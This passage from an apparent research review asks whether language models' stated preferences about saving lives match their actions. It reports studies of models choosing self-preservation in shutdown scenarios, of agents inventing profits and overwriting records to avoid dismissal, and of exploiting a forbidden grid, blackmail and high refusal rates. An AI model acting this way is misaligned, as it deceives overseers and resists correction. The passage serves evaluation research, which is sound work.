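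This shows that stories can change how a model acts, but not that stories caused the original problem. Training on chat answers instead of stories worked at least as well. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. That improvement does not show that a shortage of good advice caused the blackmail, and the same reasoning applies to science fiction.

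The least certain claim is that fiction is responsible. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, although Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) put fiction in its headline. Non-fiction is also a plausible source. When Grosse and colleagues examined answers in which an assistant planned to seize resources, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* can't show whether fiction or non-fiction is responsible, because it removed both.

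The two projects' results also differ on whether stories help. Tice and colleagues added fiction with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions. They suggest that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that their small models may have struggled to apply the lessons elsewhere. Anthropic used larger models and wrote many of its stories to explain the characters' reasoning. Ordinary disaster novels may be closer to the fiction that had little effect, which is a reason to doubt that every rescue story teaches a model to save people.

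A novel about evil AI may teach a model both that AI systems resist shutdown and that people defeat them in the end. Anyone counting such stories in a corpus should therefore record how the AI behaves separately from what happens to humanity.

### The view that models inherit human plots

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, make the broadest case that models inherit the tendency from pretraining text. They argue that people write to hold attention, so even blogs and news articles contain heroes, villains, underdogs and conflicts that get resolved. In their view, a model trained to predict this writing must learn its patterns, which then appear outside fiction and grow stronger in long conversations. The paper is a literature review, with no new experiments and no count of how often these patterns occur in training text.

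The argument is partly persuasive in the asteroid case. Pretraining does push a model towards the patterns in similar text, and a story that opens with a threat usually needs some resolution, but extinction is also a resolution. A tendency towards conflict and resolution therefore predicts only that something decisive will happen to the asteroid or the Earth, and it would take a count of outcomes to show which is more likely. The argument is also too broad. Human writing contains rebels and traitors as well as rescuers, and the paper predicts that models will reproduce both protective and adversarial roles but does not specify when each should appear.

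The paper by Rigby and colleagues is weakest on alignment training. Rigby and colleagues cite a study in which models played virtuous characters well and villains badly. The researchers who ran the study attributed the difference mainly to safety training. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training is itself a product of human text in which most characters are kind. But if every effect of post-training counts as inherited from human writing, no comparison between a base model and the assistant trained from it could be evidence against inheritance.

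The narrower claim that human text alone explains cheerful output can be tested, because it implies that base models should be about as cheerful as assistants. Some evidence already goes against it. Most of the excess praise in Llama 2's book reviews appeared only after post-training, and Olmo 3's base model wrote far more conflict than its assistant did. Rigby and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF changes models so much that it is hard to attribute their behaviour to storytelling in the original text.

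They also propose ways to falsify their hypothesis. It would fail if, for example, heroes and villains became no more common in a model's output as a conversation grew longer. That would test whether stories take over long conversations, but not why humanity survives in a short one. A more useful proposal here is to fine-tune one copy of a model on texts with traditional plots and another on equally long texts without them, then compare the two on unrelated tasks. To apply this to survival, both sets of texts should describe the same disasters with the same number of survivors. If the copy trained on plots then rescued humanity more often in a new asteroid scenario, the plot structure would be responsible, since both sets of texts would contain equal numbers of survivors and deaths.

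## Testing whether stated preferences govern behaviour

A model that says it would rather an asteroid missed the Earth than receive $1 million has only picked one sentence over another. Three kinds of test check whether such preferences also affect what the model does. In the first, a researcher asks the model what someone should do, then puts the model in that person's position. In the second, the model chooses between two tasks and has to do the one it chose. The third and most demanding test offers an outcome the model prefers, such as lives saved, as a reward for good work and checks whether the work improves. What a model says and what it does could come from different stages of training, so the results affect where to look for the source of a survival tendency.

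### Judging an action, then taking it

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested models on 248 scenarios, half written by Claude and half by GPT. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. Emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average last quarter, and the hospital earns a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes. The bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. She can report 38 minutes, adjust some records so she can report 29, or ask for an extension.

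The model answers in two separate conversations. In one, it reads about Dana, reasons in writing and states which option is right. In the other, the prompt includes "You are Dana", and the model must reply with only a letter. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open assistant, consistently answered that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it played Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Every scenario has a control version without the pressure. With mundane details in place of the bonus and the threat to Dana's job, the model no longer chose the false figure most of the time. The controls are needed because the two conversations differ in more than the model's role. The model reasons before it judges but not before it acts, so its judgement and its action would sometimes disagree even without the pressure.

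Olmo usually took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of the screened scenarios, compared with 10% of their twins. When a system prompt instructed it to take the wrong action, the figure was 58%. The 19% covers only 136 scenarios, selected because Olmo's own actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgement, so it isn't a rate for all the scenarios. Some of the 136 are variants of the original 248. The 10-point difference between the screened scenarios and their twins is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19 points.

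A finer measure uses the probability that the model gives to the wrong option, and subtracts the gap in the twins from the gap under pressure:

> excess = (p_act − p_judge) − (p_act,twin − p_judge,twin)

| Olmo's probability for the wrong option | Acting | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
| Without pressure | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

The excess is 5.4 points before rounding (interval 2.1 to 8.6). Two thirds of the gap between judging and acting was therefore present without any pressure. In a study without twins, the whole gap would have been wrongly attributed to temptation.

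The scenarios closest to survival are those in which the wrong option harms someone who isn't present. Olmo took that option against its own judgement in 22% of them, about the same rate as in the other groups. But only 18 such scenarios passed the screening, and the interval for that rate runs from 6% to 41%, so a moderate reluctance to harm people would not have shown up.

### The same weights with different post-training

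Reblitz-Richardson then compared five assistants on 586 scenarios chosen without regard to any model's behaviour. Each model received prompts in its usual chat format and answered with only a letter, both when judging and when acting.

| Assistant | Excess (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
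| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

An explicit order to take the wrong action moved every model by 50 to 62 points, so the method could detect a change in each one. The effect of pressure was small by comparison, even in the two models where it appeared.

The most informative comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3, which were both trained from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights. Their excesses differ by 2.7 points (interval 1.7 to 3.7), and pretraining can't explain the difference because it was the same for both. Tulu 3 already showed no excess after supervised fine-tuning, so the difference probably arises early in post-training. The two developers used different data, methods and chat templates, and any of these could be responsible.

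The comparison does not show whether Meta's training added the gap or the Allen Institute's removed it. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson would need a reliable measurement of the base model. In plain-text format, Llama's base model had an excess of 0.0 points and Olmo's had 1.7, which suggests that Olmo's gap began in pretraining. But the same format gives misleading results for later checkpoints. With no pressure, Olmo's SFT checkpoint leaned towards the wrong option by 3.3 points when acting in chat format, and away from it by 1.9 points in plain text. The base model's 1.7 points are therefore not a reliable baseline for measuring the effect of later training.

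By contrast, DPO left Olmo's excess about the same, but it made the model lean 1.1 points further towards the advantageous wrong option when acting, even with nothing at stake. Tulu 3 shifted by 1.7 points at the same stage. These shifts were small, but they moved the models' choices away from their own judgements. If DPO made a model more likely to say that Ines should save the town, a researcher couldn't assume that it also made the model more likely to save the town when acting as Ines.

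### When following a rule harms someone

Asking a model to reason about what is at stake before acting brought its actions closer to its judgements. Reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by 35 points in Llama 3.1 Instruct and 8 points in Olmo, compared with restating the situation at similar length. These figures aren't comparable with each other, because a length limit cut off most of Olmo's reasoning.

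In nearly all of these scenarios, the option that follows the rule is also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built another 264 in which following the rule does more harm. An agent must get written approval before acting, but if it waits, someone who isn't present will suffer an imminent loss. The agent can obey the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but happens too late to prevent the loss.

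GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 54% of 258 usable scenarios without reasoning and in 25% after reasoning. It switched from breaking the rule to obeying it in 42 scenarios, and from obeying to breaking it in two. Reasoning also moved Olmo towards obeying the rule, while Llama shifted towards contacting the approver. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten scenarios by hand and chose to break the rule in nine of them.

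In a test of rescue, obedience to rules can be mistaken for concern or indifference. Suppose a model could save lives by launching an interceptor, but it may launch only with a signed order, and the general who signs such orders is asleep. If the model waits for the signature, people die, but it may have waited out of respect for procedure rather than indifference to their lives. The reverse problem arises when a simulation forbids the harmful action, because the model can then protect people just by obeying. A sound test therefore needs one version where the rule protects people and another where it endangers them.

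### How forced choices create apparent preferences

These experiments offered a neutral option in most scenarios. Many other experiments make the model choose between two answers, which can make it appear to have a preference it doesn't have. If a model gives answer A a probability of 51% and answer B 49%, a program that always selects the more probable token will return A every time, so a near-tie looks like a strong preference. Enough of these answers will produce a ranking of any list, whether or not the model has priorities.

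*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects the match between what models say and what they choose. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and ranked the values by which ones the models chose. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", but the researchers discarded these neutral answers before ranking.

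| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model can answer the abstract questions neutrally, the comparisons in which it had little preference drop out, and the remaining ones better predict its choices in the dilemmas. When it can also answer the dilemmas neutrally, so few choices remain that there is little to rank. Some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma. A correlation near zero may therefore mean only that these models rarely chose one side, and doesn't show that they act against their values.

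A high correlation can also hide the one preference that matters here. Spearman's rank correlation, which the study used, is:

> ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose a model ranks the protection of life first of 16 values when asked and last in its choices, while the other 15 keep their order and each move up one place. The squared rank differences sum to 15² + 15, or 240, which gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.65. The model's values would look fairly consistent overall, even though its top stated value came last in its choices. A survival study should therefore report how the protection of life ranks in each setting as well as the overall correlation.

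Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further from it.

### Making models do the tasks they choose

In all these dilemmas, nothing happens to the model after it answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that this makes the answers stated preferences, however detailed the dilemma. They criticise an earlier study for describing models' answers about a runaway trolley as revealed preferences. In their own experiments, each of 20 models had to choose between two tasks and then immediately start the one it chose.

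The experiments offered three kinds of choice:

- **A short or long version of one task.** Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The long version was always twice the length of the short one.
- **Two questions to answer.** Most came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers also wrote 20 "leisure" questions to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything.
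- **Two professional tasks.** These came from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work in 44 occupations. The researchers stopped the output after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

Among tasks of equal length, models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all models preferred the leisure questions to every category of real ones. All 20 models avoided questions when the person asking was unlikely to welcome an honest answer. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, which means a model offered one of each would choose the unwelcome one only about 14% of the time.

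No task had lives at stake, so the study can't show whether models would work to save people. But the models' aversion to giving unwelcome answers could affect a study of survival preferences. Suppose a model can answer either "Will my brother survive this diagnosis?" or "Will my brother enjoy this film?" If it picks the film because the honest medical answer is bad news, it is avoiding an awkward conversation, not helping the brother. The models also preferred questions whose writers sounded distressed, so they weren't simply avoiding unhappy people.

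Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences arose without anyone training for them, because developers have no obvious reason to make models avoid tedious work. They had no base models to test, so they can't tell whether the preferences come from pretraining or are a side effect of post-training. The preference for leisure questions may simply reflect familiarity, since answering them requires the kind of text a model already writes most readily.

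A test of whether a stated preference for survival governs behaviour could offer a model two proofreading jobs of equal length and difficulty, one on an evacuation plan and one on a holiday brochure. The researcher would also need matching pairs of jobs in which the evacuation took place years ago, because the model might choose evacuation plans for their topic, whether or not lives are at stake.

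### Offering lives as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes, then fitted utilities to the choices much as Mazeika and colleagues had. Most outcomes were lives saved, with people grouped by nationality or religion and animals by species. The rest were political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of new choices on average, so the models' stated preferences were consistent.

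The researchers then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the same research, gives an example in which an essay in favour of bike lanes could save 60 giant pandas. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which version was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

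Finding no difference would mean little if the models were already performing as well as they could. That was a real possibility, because telling them to try as hard as they could hadn't raised their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The researchers therefore chose tasks where such instructions did improve the work: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

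| Prompt A | Prompt B | Judges preferred A's work | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Told to make the greatest effort | Not told | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

(The wording of the role changed with the task.)

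The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The upper end of the interval is 3.6 points above chance, about a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort. Larger differences in utility didn't produce a detectable effect, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. This comparison is the most relevant to survival, because many of the low-ranked outcomes also saved lives.

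This is good evidence that a model doesn't try harder for outcomes it ranks highly, but weaker evidence that it is indifferent to lives. A conscientious assistant might write an equally good essay whatever the sponsor promised, because the user still wants a good essay. Telling the model to try harder changes the request, which would explain why that improved the essays.

The models did respond to harmful outcomes, such as funding research into bioweapons. Even excluding outright refusals, their work was worse than when nothing was at stake. Models may therefore hold back when success would kill people but not try harder when it would save them. This resembles the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers chose harmful outcomes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, while the life-saving outcomes came from the models'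 own rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that troubling preferences, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. That goes further than their evidence, because many uses of AI involve making choices rather than exerting effort. A model that ranks patients for a hospital could act on its preferences without trying any harder. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite a study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

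### Emergencies that threaten the agent

Simulated emergencies test a different conflict, in which the agent can protect people only at some risk to itself. *Survival at Any Cost?* tested 11 models in a simulation where copies of a model could draw on a forbidden power grid that supplied hospitals. Some models behaved ethically throughout, some exploited the grid, and the rest behaved differently depending on the circumstances. Scarcity led many models to commit more violations. Giving the agents simulated feelings of guilt and satisfaction reduced violations considerably, which shows that the setup around a model can greatly change what its agents do.

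The 1,000 shutdown cases that Lu and colleagues built, in which an AI system can save itself only by harming society, combine 20 fields of work, 10 roles for the system and 5 kinds of crisis. Some models refused so often that it is hard to say how they would act. The table gives the choices in the "inner" thoughts that the prompt told each model to keep hidden:

| Model | Safe | Self-preserving | Refused |
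|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 7.3% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 14.1% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.8% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 made the self-preserving choice in about 4% of the cases it answered. Counting every refusal as a self-preserving choice would raise its rate to 35% of all cases. GPT-OSS-120B answered only about four cases in a thousand, so its low rate is almost no evidence of what it would do if it had to act. Qwen3 30B Thinking answered every case and nearly always chose safely in its hidden thoughts, but it made the self-preserving choice in 25.3% of the thoughts it believed users would see. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that hidden thoughts reveal a model's real motives.

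A model's refusal can affect the outcome of an emergency. If a user asks which button launches the interceptor that would stop an asteroid, and the model declines to discuss weapons, the asteroid still arrives. In a shutdown scenario, a refusal might leave everyone unharmed. Researchers should therefore state what happens in each scenario if the agent does nothing, and score refusals by that outcome.

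Asking for a hidden thought also seems to make models behave worse. For three small models, Lu and colleagues later asked for a single choice, without separate public and hidden thoughts:

| Self-preserving choices | Hidden thought | Public thought | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25.8% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.9% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 14.0% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

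Refusals may account for part of the drop, but the pattern suggests that a prompt about concealment makes the models more likely to play a schemer. Other wording had as large an effect. When the researchers added a paragraph saying that the mission mattered most and that the model would be useless once shut down, Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 8.2% to 46.4%.

Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which models acted through software instead of choosing from a list. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed a company's accounts and learned that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three models each invented a profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Some also overwrote the original records. Five runs per model give only rough rates, and the victims were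 board members whose lives were not in danger. Still, the experiment shows that self-preserving behaviour isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

### Do models protect the lives they say they value?

Stated preferences don't reliably govern behaviour, though the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments measured how a model ranks human lives and then gave it control over the same lives. Zhou and Ackerman came closest, and found that models did no better work for the lives they preferred. Payne's war games also suggest this, since current assistants used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. Models differ, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the forbidden grid and usually shared its energy in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment.

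A direct test could borrow Reblitz-Richardson's design. The model would first judge 200 cases in which an AI system can save a town only by accepting its own shutdown, then face the same cases as that system. In the twins, saving the town would cost it nothing. Suppose the results were:

| Rescue rate (invented) | Judging | Acting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue leads to shutdown | 96% | 74% | 22 points |
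| Rescue costs nothing | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

The threat of shutdown would account for 18 points of the gap. A researcher would conclude from the judgements alone that the model puts human life first, and couldn't tell from the 74% alone how much of the shortfall came from self-preservation. Repeating the test in the same chat format after SFT, DPO and later training would show whether each stage changed what the model says about rescue, what it does, or both.

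### Is simulated action another kind of story?

A language model is predicting text both when it launches an imaginary interceptor and when it writes a story in which Ines launches one. Prompts about doomed cities and secret plans resemble the opening of a thriller, so models may recognise that the situation isn't real, or continue it as they would a story. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this happened in Anthropic's blackmail test. If models do either, their simulated actions are weak evidence of their preferences, and agreement between those actions and their story endings may only show that they treat both as fiction.

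Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that a situation is a test or a game. When Reblitz-Richardson told Olmo that the prompts were part of an internal safety evaluation, its gap between acting and judging shrank by about 1 point when nothing was at stake, and the effect of pressure didn't detectably change. But Olmo is a small model, and being told about a test is different from working out that one is happening. Calling the situation a game had a much larger effect on GPT-4o in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, though they ran very few trials.

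A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that models could probably tell the competition was fake. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the models' work, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. Neither reply is conclusive, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons may hold back even if it thinks the sponsor is made up, and written reasoning can leave out what drives a choice. In the cases Lu and colleagues built, when Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose self-preservation in a hidden thought, their reasoning leaned towards it less than half the time.

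The objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' study. A model that chooses to alphabetise 160 words has to do it, whether or not it suspects a test, and few of the choices the study offered had an obviously correct answer. Preferences about saving lives are harder to test this way. No ethical experiment can put real people at risk, so researchers can give the model real work but have to invent the people it would save.

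A model that is continuing a thriller can also cause harm if a company has connected it to real equipment, because a program will carry out the commands it writes. Simulations can therefore help predict what an agent will do when real prompts resemble the simulated ones, even if they don't reveal what it prefers. They are less useful for predicting what it will do in an emergency presented as a page of sensor readings.

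Researchers could test for storytelling by changing the genre and the consequences separately. One version of the asteroid case would read like a thriller and the other like a technical log. In half of each, launching the interceptor would save the town, and in the other half it would push the asteroid onto it. The following rates are invented:

| How often the model launches | Launching saves the town | Launching destroys the town |
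|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 90% | 80% |
| Technical log | 88% | 10% |

This model's decision depends on the danger to people when the scenario is written as a log, but in a thriller it launches almost regardless of who dies, perhaps because heroes in thrillers rarely do nothing. In a study that used only the thriller in which launching saves the town, its 90% launch rate would have looked like concern for human life. Running all four versions at each stage of post-training would show whether training had made the model more responsive to the people in danger or only more likely to act like a hero in a story.
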